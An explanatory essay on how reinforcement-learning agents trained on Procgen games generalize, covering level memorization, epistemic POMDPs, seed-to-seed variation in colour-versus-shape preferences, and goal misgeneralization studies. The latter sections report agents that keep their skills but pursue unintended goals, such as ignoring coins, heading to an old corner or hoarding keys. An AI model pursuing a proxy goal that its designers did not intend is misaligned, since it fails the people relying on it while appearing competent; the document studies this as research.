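Real agents may combine the two rules. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) note in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the goal in Ninja, a mushroom, is always to the player's right, and that the player has to explore the level to find it. An agent looking for the mushroom must therefore start by going right before it can see it. The rule "go right, and head for the mushroom once it appears" earns as much reward in training as "go right". Heading for the mushroom adds reward only where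 going right would miss it.

### Levels that an agent can learn by heart

The ambiguity between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level is built into the generator, so it would remain even after training on every possible level. Another ambiguity exists only because the training set is small. With 200 training levels, an agent can succeed either by learning to play the game or by recognizing particular screens and repeating whatever worked there. The standard agent sees one image at a time and has no memory, so it can't count its steps and replay a list of button presses. To memorize levels, it would have to link individual images to actions. Procgen's varied backgrounds make this easier because they help distinguish the levels.

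In Heist, agents can get much better at the training levels without getting much better at unseen ones. After 25 million steps, Keshari's agents averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones. An agent pressing buttons at random averaged 3.54 and 3.15, so the trained agents were about twice as good as chance on familiar levels and no better than chance on new ones. At 8 million steps they had averaged 4.42 and 2.88, so the longer runs, which also used more parallel copies of the game, raised the training score but barely changed the unseen one. Ordinary PPO agents trained by Raileanu and Fergus had a similar gap, scoring 7.1 on training levels and 2.5 on unseen ones.

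The agents may have memorized individual screens, or they may have learned a broader rule that happens to work on the 200 training levels and fails elsewhere. These averages don't show which. An agent that had learned to play Heist could also score 6.94 in training, so the training score alone can't distinguish it from these agents.

### Why an unseen level is like a game with hidden information

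*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that coping with unseen examples is harder for an agent that acts repeatedly than for an image classifier. It illustrates this with an imaginary robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In a limited set of training zoos, it can learn to read every map correctly, so reading the map earns more reward than peeking. In new zoos, it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, peeking would have been better, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

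They then built a case in which the competing solutions really are equal in training. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset and has to name its category, out of ten. A wrong guess costs 1 point, and the agent must guess again about the same picture until it is right or has used 20 guesses. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with deep Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action and takes the best one. They compared it with two variants. All three did equally well in training, where the first guess was right, but they reacted differently to a mistake:

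- The original agent repeated the same wrong guess.
- The second agent guessed at random after its first mistake.
- The third agent worked by elimination, moving on to its next most likely category each time.

The original agent did worst on new pictures. As a rough calculation, suppose the first guess is right for 90 per cent of them. The original agent loses 20 points on each of the others, an average of 2 points per picture. Guessing randomly after the first mistake reduces the average loss to about 0.88. Elimination reduces it to 0.5, even if the later guesses come in no useful order. Training had not favoured these better reactions because the trained agent no longer made mistakes on the training pictures.

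The picture determines its category, so an agent that knew the rule connecting pictures to categories would never need a second guess. In reinforcement learning terms, the task is fully observed, meaning that the current image contains everything needed to choose the best action. But an agent with limited training doesn't know which of many possible rules is correct, and it can't work this out from the picture alone. Ghosh and colleagues treat the unknown rule as a hidden part of the game and call the result an epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" refers to what the agent doesn't know, and a POMDP, or "partially observable Markov decision process", is the standard model of a task with hidden information.

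Formally, let D be everything the agent could learn from its training levels, and let P(M | D) be the probability that the true game is M, given D. In each episode of the epistemic POMDP, chance picks a game M from this distribution, and the agent plays without knowing which one it got. The expected return of a policy π is

J_epistemic(π) = E over M ~ P(M | D) of J(π, M)

If the probabilities assigned before training were reasonable, this equals π's expected return at test time. So the best policy for new levels is the one that does best on average over all the games that the training levels leave possible, and finding it is a different goal from maximizing the score on the training levels.

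The best policy by this standard need not be optimal in any of the possible games. In one of their examples, "stay" always gives a reward of 0, "switch 1" gives 1 in game A and −2 in game B, and "switch 2" gives −2 in game A and 1 in game B. If the two games are equally likely, each switch averages −0.5, so staying is best, even though an agent that knew which game it was playing would never stay.

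Good policies for an epistemic POMDP usually need memory, because a failed attempt is evidence about what is hidden. An agent without memory, like most Procgen agents, can only hedge by acting at random. Ghosh and colleagues derive the best way to do this in the guessing task with unlimited guesses and no discounting. The agent should choose each category with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If two categories have chances of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent should pick them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and it will make 0.8 wrong guesses on average. Picking them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 raises the average to 1.0, and always picking the first would mean guessing forever on a fifth of the pictures. Similarly, an agent in a maze would go straight where the layout resembles the training mazes and explore at random where it doesn't. Adding the same randomness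 everywhere can fail badly, because it also spoils moves the agent already has right.

The idea also applies to the coin and the end of the level. If both remain possible targets, an agent that visited one and then tried the other would do well whichever one gave the reward. An agent trained with PPO on CoinRun has no opportunity to learn this, because the first visit always ends the episode.

### Approximating the uncertainty with four agents

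Nobody can list all the games compatible with 200 Procgen levels, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate them with an ensemble method called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). It trains four policies, each representing one guess about what the game is like. Each policy trains on its own sample of 200 levels, drawn with replacement from the original 200. Some levels repeat, so a sample contains about 127 different ones.

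LEEP combines the four policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If three policies always go right at a junction and the fourth always goes left, the combined policy goes each way half the time. If LEEP averaged the probabilities instead, the combined policy would go left only a quarter of the time. During training, each policy maximizes its own reward minus a penalty for differing from the combined policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

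Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, with five runs each. LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and in BigFish it matched PPO's return with less variation between runs. The difference was largest in Maze with only 50 training levels, where PPO's return on unseen mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP's return did not decline in this way.

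Two altered versions of LEEP did better than PPO in Maze but worse than LEEP itself. One trained the four policies without the penalty, and the other averaged the policies instead of taking the highest probabilities. LEEP's advantage therefore doesn't come only from having four networks. But the results don't establish that LEEP works by representing uncertainty about the game. The penalty also keeps each policy from fitting its own levels too closely, which might help for simpler reasons. Ghosh and colleagues chose four games with large generalization gaps, tuned the strength of the penalty on Maze, and describe the four samples as a crude approximation.

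Later work gives the idea some independent support. Keshari notes that *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman and colleagues, 2023) improved results on unseen Procgen levels by having the agent take exploratory actions at test time.

### What the critic has to remember

Agents trained on a small set of levels can also differ in how they estimate values. Raileanu and Fergus compare two Ninja levels whose first screens show the same arrangement of player, bombs and platform against different backgrounds. The right action is the same in both, but a PPO agent needed 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a discount factor of 0.999, the value of the first screen is 10 · 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76 in the short level and 10 · 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51 in the long one. Because the objects are arranged the same way in both, the critic can predict this difference only by recognizing the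 level, for instance by associating a black background with a higher value than a blue one.

The actor and the critic usually share most of their network, so features the critic uses to identify levels are also available to the actor. The actor may come to depend on these features, including details of the background, even though the background doesn't affect which action is best. Two agents could take the same actions throughout training but differ in whether a new background would make them play worse.

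Raileanu and Fergus found signs of such memorization when they tracked the critic's value estimates through a Ninja level. The estimates rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, as they would if the critic had memorized the number of steps remaining, when the agent had trained on 200 levels but not when it had trained on 10,000. Across agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels, those trained on more levels had larger value errors and scored better on unseen levels. This correlation is weak evidence that accurate values harm generalization, because training on more levels makes values harder to memorize and improves generalization anyway.

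A redesigned agent provides a better test. Giving the actor its own network doesn't work well, because the actor learns useful features from predicting values. Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the actor's network to predict advantages instead. An advantage compares actions within one state, so the length of the level largely cancels out. In the two Ninja levels, one wasted step loses 0.0098 points in the short level and 0.0095 in the long one. These differ by 0.0003, while the values differ by 0.25.

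With PPO's score set to 100, this agent averaged 162 on unseen levels across the sixteen games, over ten runs. Two partial versions generalized less well, one with a separate critic but an actor network still trained to predict values, and the other with a shared network that predicted advantages. That supports the claim that value prediction was part of the problem, though not in every game. The full agent also averaged 131 on the training levels, so some of its gain came from better learning overall. In Maze, its generalization gap narrowed only because its training score fell from 9.1 to 6.6, while its score on unseen mazes stayed at 5.5.

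Later measurements agree with the mechanism that Raileanu and Fergus proposed. Garcin and colleagues found that using separate networks for the actor and critic leaves less information about the level in the actor and more in the critic. Liu and colleagues found that telling only the critic which level is being played usually improves play on unseen levels.

### Different weights for the same function

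Two agents could give every action the same probability on every possible image and still have different weights, because the order of the units (neurons) in a layer is arbitrary. The last shared layer in Keshari's agents has 256 units, which can be ordered in 256! ≈ 8.6 · 10⁵⁰⁶ ways that all give the same policy.

A network's parameters can also vary continuously without changing its policy. Many networks, including the usual Procgen ones, use units that output max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Doubling a unit's input weights and constant doubles its output, and halving its output weights cancels the change. The policy's final step turns each of 15 scores, z, into a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of all 15 exponentials. Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't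 change.

Agents with these differences would act alike even on altered levels, so no test of behaviour can detect the differences, and none is needed. But the differences make it risky to average the weights of two networks. Suppose one network's first unit responds to coins and its second to saws, while another network's first unit responds to saws and its second to coins. Averaging the weights would produce two units that each respond partly to coins and partly to saws, and the resulting agent might play worse than either original.

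Networks can also compute different functions that give the same outputs for every image the game displays. A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible values, and CoinRun's generator can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible images. For example, it never produces a coin halfway through a level. Training changes the weights only in response to images the agent encounters, so the network's output for an image with a coin there is a by-product of what it learned from other images.

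## What happened when one maze agent was retrained hundreds of times?

A network's response to an object that was absent from its training could easily vary from one training run to the next. The most direct test of this used Maze. Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line, placed it randomly in each maze, and trained an agent to reach it. They then tested the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent could choose by colour or by shape, and it usually chose by colour, going to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Those trials exclude mazes where the agent could reach the gem only by going through the red line.

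With 102 trials, the agent's true rate probably lies between 81 and 94 per cent. More trials would narrow the range but would still measure only one agent. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several training seeds. Repeating the experiment hundreds of times would have taken thousands of hours on a graphics processor, since each run took about 30 hours.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) shrank the maze to make repeated training practical. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

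### A smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first reran the original code and noticed that objects could disappear from the images the agent receives. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64. In the largest mazes, each square ends up two or three pixels across, and a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time.

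This weakens the original result. If the two objects vanish independently, the agent could see both in only about 40 per cent of the mazes. In another 40 per cent it could see only the gem, and going to the gem there doesn't show that it prefers colour to shape. The objects also differed in small ways unrelated to the question. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

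The new version always used a 5 by 5 maze, which left the objects large enough to see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the line and the gem in pure colours and removed all dead ends from the maze. An ordinary Procgen maze has no loops, so one object can block the only path to the other. Without dead ends, the agent can walk around the blocking object. In the test mazes, reaching either object ended the episode.

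The researchers kept PPO and the IMPALA network. Each agent now took about 40 minutes to train, compared with 40 hours for the original, so training 100 agents took about 67 hours of computing instead of 4,000. The first agent they trained this way preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as the original had.

### Measuring preference and competence

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested every agent on the same 1,000 unseen mazes and measured its preference and competence. Preference is the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object before the other. Competence is the mean episode length. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach a goal, while an agent moving at random takes about 96. They needed to measure competence because even a random agent usually reaches one of the objects by chance before time runs out, which doesn't show a preference.

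The mean number of steps can be misleading when an agent gets stuck in a few mazes. An episode in the original game ends after 500 steps, so an agent that takes 4 steps in most mazes but gets stuck in just over 1 per cent of them has a mean of 10. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention that an agent could have a mean of 200 and a median of 4, though they rarely saw this.

An agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident, so measuring its preference also requires a baseline. To measure how often this happens, the researchers put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time. An agent that always heads for the line would therefore reach it first in only about 80 per cent of mazes, so the researchers count 80 per cent as a full preference.

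The same reasoning gives a scale for weaker preferences. Suppose an agent heads for object A in a fraction f of the mazes and for object B in the rest, and hits the wrong object first 20 per cent of the time. Its measured preference for A is then

0.8f + 0.2(1 − f) = 0.2 + 0.6f

An agent that reaches A first in 50 per cent of mazes has no preference, and one that reaches it first in 65 per cent is heading for A in three quarters of them. This conversion fails if the agent steers around the other object. Some agents trained on a red line reached it first in more than 80 per cent of mazes when the alternative was a blue or green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have treated the other lines as walls.

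With 1,000 test mazes, the standard error of an agent's measured preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance in the selection of mazes can't explain a gap of 20 or 30 points between two agents.

### One hundred agents, three different lines

The first batch consisted of 100 agents, each trained for 10 million steps to reach a yellow line, with Procgen's usual textured backgrounds. They differed only in their training seed. When they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most remained competent and strongly preferred the gem. Several were equally competent but had no preference.

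Ramanauskas and Şimşek then gave the same 100 agents a green line instead of the red one. Most were still competent, but now many went for the green line and others for the yellow gem. Testing them only with the red line would have suggested that nearly all of them had learned the same thing. With a blue line, some agents were no longer competent.

Many of these agents chose the gem over a red line but chose a green line over the gem. This is hard to explain if each agent favours either colour or shape. An agent that goes by shape should choose the line both times, and one that goes by colour should choose the gem both times.

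### Colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the network receives colour. An image reaches it as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue. A network can therefore find a yellow line against black using the red channel, the green channel or both, and it earns the same reward in each case.

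After training, the channel an agent uses determines which new objects it can detect. The table shows what an agent that uses only one channel would receive on a black background.

| Channel in use | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem | Red line and green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible; the line looks just like the training line | Only the gem visible | Only the red line visible |
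| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible; the line looks just like the training line | Only the green line visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel would choose the gem over a red line, which looks like a preference for colour. It would also choose a green line over the gem, which looks like a preference for shape, even though its network could be doing the same thing in both tests.

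Shape still has some effect, however. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that responded only to brightness would not favour the line. If an agent does favour the line, it must also be responding to the object's outline or size.

The textured backgrounds complicate this, because their colours are not spread evenly over the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this was why the red and green lines had produced such different results. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the two results became much more similar. With grey backgrounds the difference disappeared, although more agents lost competence. Both outcomes support the idea that the backgrounds influence which channel an agent comes to use.

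The researchers also made the 100 black-background agents choose between a red line and a green line. About as many preferred red as preferred green, and many had no strong preference, as would be expected if the agents use both channels. That explanation fits less well with another result: the agents that preferred red lost some competence in this test, while those that preferred green did not. The colours of the walls or the mouse might explain the difference.

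If the channel explanation is right, the agents that favour a green line over a red one should also favour the yellow gem over a red line, since both preferences would come from seeing red poorly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a linear regression across the 100 agents and found that the first preference accounts for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a correlation of about 0.75.

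This is good evidence that channels matter, but it leaves 44 per cent of the variation unexplained, and the error from testing on 1,000 mazes is probably too small to account for much of that. Both tests also use the red line, so an agent that avoided red objects for some other reason, perhaps because they resembled walls, would score high on both. Blanking out one channel while an agent plays would be a more direct test, because an agent that depends on that channel should fail to find the yellow line.

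Some agents clearly don't fit. Agent-8894, named after its training seed, preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned to recognize the line's shape and, less strongly, to favour green.

### The 512 white-line agents

Such exceptions led Ramanauskas and Şimşek to train their largest batch, 512 agents that learned to reach a white line on a black background. Again, only the training seed differed. White is bright in all three color channels, so there were more ways to find the line than with yellow. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, for a total of about 5.6 million episodes. They then looked for unusual agents by sorting the results and using software that detects clusters and outliers.

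Of the 512 agents, only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single pure colour, but it strongly preferred purple lines, which combine red and blue. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 had trained on a white line but showed no preference for it over a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, which both agents seemed to ignore.

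A trait as rare as Agent-439's would almost never turn up in an ordinary Procgen study. If it occurs with probability p in each independent training run, the chance that at least one of n runs shows it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/512, the formula gives these chances:

| Training runs | Chance of at least one such agent |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 17.8% |
| 512 | 63.2% |
| 1,533 | 95.0% |

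Completing 1,533 runs of 40 minutes each would take one graphics processor about six weeks. In the original maze, where each run takes 40 hours, it would take seven years.

The rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single case in 512 runs. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. A 95 per cent chance of seeing the trait again would require 275 runs at the higher rate and about 60,000 at the lower.

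Agents with some unusual trait are more common than agents with any particular one. The published list of unusual agents contains ten of the 512. One of them, Agent-6406, slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its scores were so close to even that Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this cycle is almost certainly a statistical accident. If the other nine are genuine, five training runs have about an 8 per cent chance of producing at least one similarly unusual agent.

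By the same arithmetic, if five agents all behave alike, we can rule out with 95 per cent confidence only a different behaviour that occurs in more than about 45 per cent of runs. Langosco and colleagues could therefore find the same behaviour with several seeds even if a sizeable minority of agents would have behaved differently.

### How well the interpretation holds up

The training seed set both the network's starting weights and the mazes it practised on. Retraining with a new seed can change what an agent does with new objects, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the weights from that of the mazes. One way to do so would be to train an agent on every combination of, for example, ten sets of starting weights and ten sets of mazes. This would require 100 runs, as many as one of the existing batches. If agents with the same starting weights behaved more alike than agents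 with the same mazes, the weights would be the more important cause.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek chose the outliers after looking at the results, so some of them may be due to chance. The 512 agents have 5,632 preference scores between them, and by chance alone about 15 of those would miss their true value by more than three standard errors. Agent-439's strong preference is too large to explain this way, but the slight preferences on the list are less certain. The estimate of 1 in 512 is also less reliable, because nobody had decided beforehand to count agents that prefer white gems to yellow lines.

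A good check would be to test the same outliers on new mazes. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) shows that similar checks on image classifiers can succeed or fail. It studies "lucky" training seeds, which produce networks with unusually high certified robustness, a proven guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter the network's answer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between robustness on one test set and on a second was at least 96.6 per cent. For networks trained on a dataset called Mars Frost, it fell as low as 31.1 per cent, so a seed that looked lucky on one test set could look ordinary on the other.

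One result contradicts the channel explanation more directly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears only in the red channel. They expected the agents to agree because the agents had no choice of channel. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in that channel, so an agent choosing between a yellow line and a red gem should go for the line. Instead, about half went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek write that they can't explain this.

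The agents may not have ignored the other channels. The walls and the mouse also have colours, so training could have given the green channel some role in finding a path. The green part of a yellow line might then resemble an obstacle. That would fit the remark about lines that agents seem to treat as walls, but nobody has tested it here. It also would not explain why Agent-1983, which trained on a red line, competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one.

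The size of the maze also limits the conclusions. An agent that needs only four steps to reach its goal has little to learn about navigation, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too uniform for agents to learn any meaningful general rule. They still expect more complex agents that learn from images to have real preferences between colour and shape. Simplifying the maze changed its size, loops, objects and visibility at once, so the channel explanation may not account for the original agent. That agent could have learned something else for mazes where the line was invisible, such as following the left-hand wall.

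### Retraining studies since 2023

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published as of October 2026. The closest successor, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), is larger in some respects but doesn't repeat the same training run. Brown and Young used PPO to train 298 agents in 8 by 8 mazes, where the goals were crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings in several colours. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then made each agent choose between objects in 276 pairs, with 100 episodes per pair.

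Shape influenced these choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had seen. The two results may be compatible, because the mazes, objects and networks differed. Each cell of Brown and Young's maze was 16 pixels wide in the agent's image, so shapes were much easier to make out than in a large Procgen maze.

Brown and Young used only one training seed for each sequence of goals, so they could not directly measure the effect of changing the seed alone. They argue that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this. Their results do suggest that part of the variation among agents comes from the training goals. They built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from the goals it trained on, with no information about its seed. When tested on agents it had not been fitted to, the model predicted choices better than the alternatives they tried,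 including one that considered only the most recent goal.

In some games, retraining produces much less variety. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained groups of eight PPO agents on Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine. When the agents were trained independently, all of them patrolled near the sea floor. When a modified method pushed the agents in a group to behave differently, some moved to shallower water. In four of five repeats, the best agent in the group stayed just below the surface and outscored every independently trained agent. Agents trained from different seeds can therefore behave alike because the training method keeps finding the same solution, even though others exist.

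Training with more seeds can also reveal differences that an average hides. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) ran 50 seeds for each training method. In a simulated gene therapy task, one form of Q-learning produced a tight cluster of agents with low returns and a wide spread of agents with higher ones. These agents differ in score, so they are not near-equivalent like the maze agents. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split in models trained to add numbers. Models that differed only in their seed fell into two groups, one good and one poor at longer sums, so an average over all the seeds would describe neither group.

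On a bigger scale, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of language models, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but models of the same size often chose different answers to individual questions. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only two runs were outliers in accuracy, both at the largest size, and they were also the only two with sudden spikes in training error.

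Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether developers of the most advanced AI models should look for signs of outlier behaviour early in training. The spikes in those two runs would have been such a sign. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found their own outliers by testing finished agents on altered mazes, so it is unclear whether anything in Agent-439's training would have revealed that it was an outlier. With ten seeds per model size, a trait that occurs in 1 of 512 runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of appearing at any given size.

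## What did high-scoring agents pursue when the game was changed?

An agent that plays well in an altered game can still score badly if it heads for the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent's skill breaks down. In slides for a conference talk, they give an example of capability failure from CoinRun, where the agent could no longer play properly after they changed the contrast of the images.

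An agent that falls into a chasm and one that runs past the coin to the end wall both get a return of 0. To tell these failures apart, researchers have to record what happened in each episode as well as the reward.

An agent that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that loses its skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order in a three-dimensional game. During training, a partner bot often showed it the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost few points. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed that bot, incurred repeated penalties, and scored far below a random policy.

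### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of the hard setting. Earlier CoinRun agents had needed far fewer levels to close the generalization gap, so a shortage of levels probably doesn't explain what these agents did when the game was changed.

When the coin was placed randomly in the test levels, the agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but they generally ignored the coin unless they happened to run into it. Langosco and colleagues reported in the version of their paper published in 2022 that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across ten training seeds, while a later version says only "multiple".

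To account for agents touching the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may still have influenced them somewhat.

They then trained more agents with the coin moved in a small share of the training levels. Moving it in 2 per cent of the levels (about 2,000) greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced it further. The researchers had described the same experiment a year earlier in a post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). A commenter there, adamShimi, said that moving the coin in 2 per cent of the levels reduced the failure to about a third.

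An agent that always runs to the end of the level loses at most 10 points in the 2 per cent of training episodes with altered levels, or 0.2 points on average, so it would still belong to the near-optimal set for ε = 0.2. Within each altered level, however, missing the coin loses the full 10 points. The altered levels also distinguish between the two hypotheses about what the game rewards, since a single visit to the end without a reward shows that the game does not reward reaching the end.

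Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a wider network with memory. They trained with ten seeds, kept the best checkpoint from each run and tested it on 1,000 episodes. They placed each coin by choosing a horizontal position and letting the coin drop until it landed on something solid. Agents trained on ordinary levels again ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle.

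When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, these agents earned nearly the same reward as before. In this replication, at least, they seem to have collected coins by accident.

Shah and colleagues also widened the range of coin positions in training. Spreading coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough to produce agents that collected coins anywhere in the level. The positions were spaced in steps of 10 per cent, so these agents had trained only with coins 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the way along.

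### Moving the cheese

In the ordinary Maze game, the cheese is in a random spot. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a version where it was always in the upper right corner, then tested them on the ordinary game. The agents ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

More variety in training helped here too, but much more slowly than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward in training.

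One possible reason is that cheese in a slightly larger region is still near the corner, so heading for the corner is still a good start. But the coins in the replication by Shah and colleagues also stayed near the end of the level, and a small range was enough there. The layout of the games may explain the rest, though nobody has tested this. A CoinRun agent running right passes every coin, so if it has learned to grab coins near the end, it can also grab them in the middle. In a maze, the paths to the corner and to the cheese may split at an early junction, and an agent that takes the wrong branch may never come near the cheese.

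### More keys than chests

In both of those games, the unintended rule worked perfectly in the original training levels. Langosco and colleagues adapted a third game, Keys and Chests, from Heist to see what happens when the unintended rule covers only a useful part of the task. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys, and uses up one key to open each chest. It is rewarded only for opening chests.

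The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In a training level with three keys and six chests, the agent can open only three chests, and it needs every key to do so. In a test level with six keys and three chests, it needs only three of the keys, so collecting the rest wastes time.

In the test levels, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some tried to reach the keys in their own inventory, shown in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to collect as many keys as possible and to visit chests sometimes. They suggest that keys may have been an easier target to learn because keys appear more often than rewards.

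adamShimi proposed a slightly different reading, in which the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. The two readings differ in what should happen after the last key. On his reading, the agent should then open every remaining chest, and its undiscounted return would be as high as possible unless time ran out. It would be inefficient, but it would hardly have failed. The agents that chased their own inventory clearly did fail, though this happened only occasionally.

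The average return was much lower in the test levels than in training, which would support the original reading if the maximum possible return were the same in both. A better check would be to run two hand-written programs on the same test levels, one that collects keys as fast as possible and one that opens chests as fast as possible, and see which one the trained agent resembles more.

Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small grid game. The agent earns a point for each apple, loses one when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. They gathered more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on the long episodes.

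The agents still pursued apples to some extent. Shah and colleagues place the agents' behaviour somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters are around. An agent can evidently misgeneralize to varying degrees, in which case no single goal describes its behaviour exactly.

### Goal or habit?

To say that a CoinRun agent "pursues" the end of the level may mean no more than that it keeps moving right. Langosco and colleagues tried to make the difference precise with a distinction that Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed in 2018. An "agent" in this sense acts towards some objective, while a "device" follows a rule that says what to do for each observation. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Its probability under each hypothesis is

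p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible objectives R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

where η is the probability assigned to each objective or device beforehand. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its return in the altered environment is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ) for the trajectories it produces there. Bayes' rule then indicates which objective the policy appears to have, since the probability of R given τ is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

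Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid of squares. Each possible objective was to reach one particular square. A device could observe only whether the square in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. They scripted four behaviours and computed the probabilities, given here as natural logarithms.

| Behaviour | log p_agt | log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
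|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal where it was in training | −5.7 | −20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | −14.1 | −30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | −72 | −69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | −10.5 | −30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method put all four behaviours in the intended categories, but they were scripts written to illustrate those categories, and the result depends on which objectives and devices are considered. Suppose something walks straight from the left edge to the right edge of an open 20-by-20 grid. A device picks one of four moves for each type of square, so a quarter of all devices go right whenever the square ahead is empty, and all of these fit the walk. The only objectives that fit it well are the squares in the last column, which are 20 out of 400, or a twentieth. The method would therefore favour a device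 over an objective by about five to one, although an observer might well say that the walker was heading for the wall.

A CoinRun agent that only runs right and jumps over hazards could count as a device for the same reason. Langosco and colleagues computed the probabilities only for the grid, and they acknowledge that useful priors are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex games. Their CoinRun network has no memory, so it can always be described as a fixed rule from images to buttons. Describing it by a goal is useful if that better predicts its behaviour in games it has not yet played.

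Shah and colleagues offer a looser definition that needs no priors. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it amounts to doing the corresponding task well, even if the network doesn't represent the goal internally, so a simple habit of moving right can count. They also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the altered game, meaning that a little extra training would be enough for it to do the task well.

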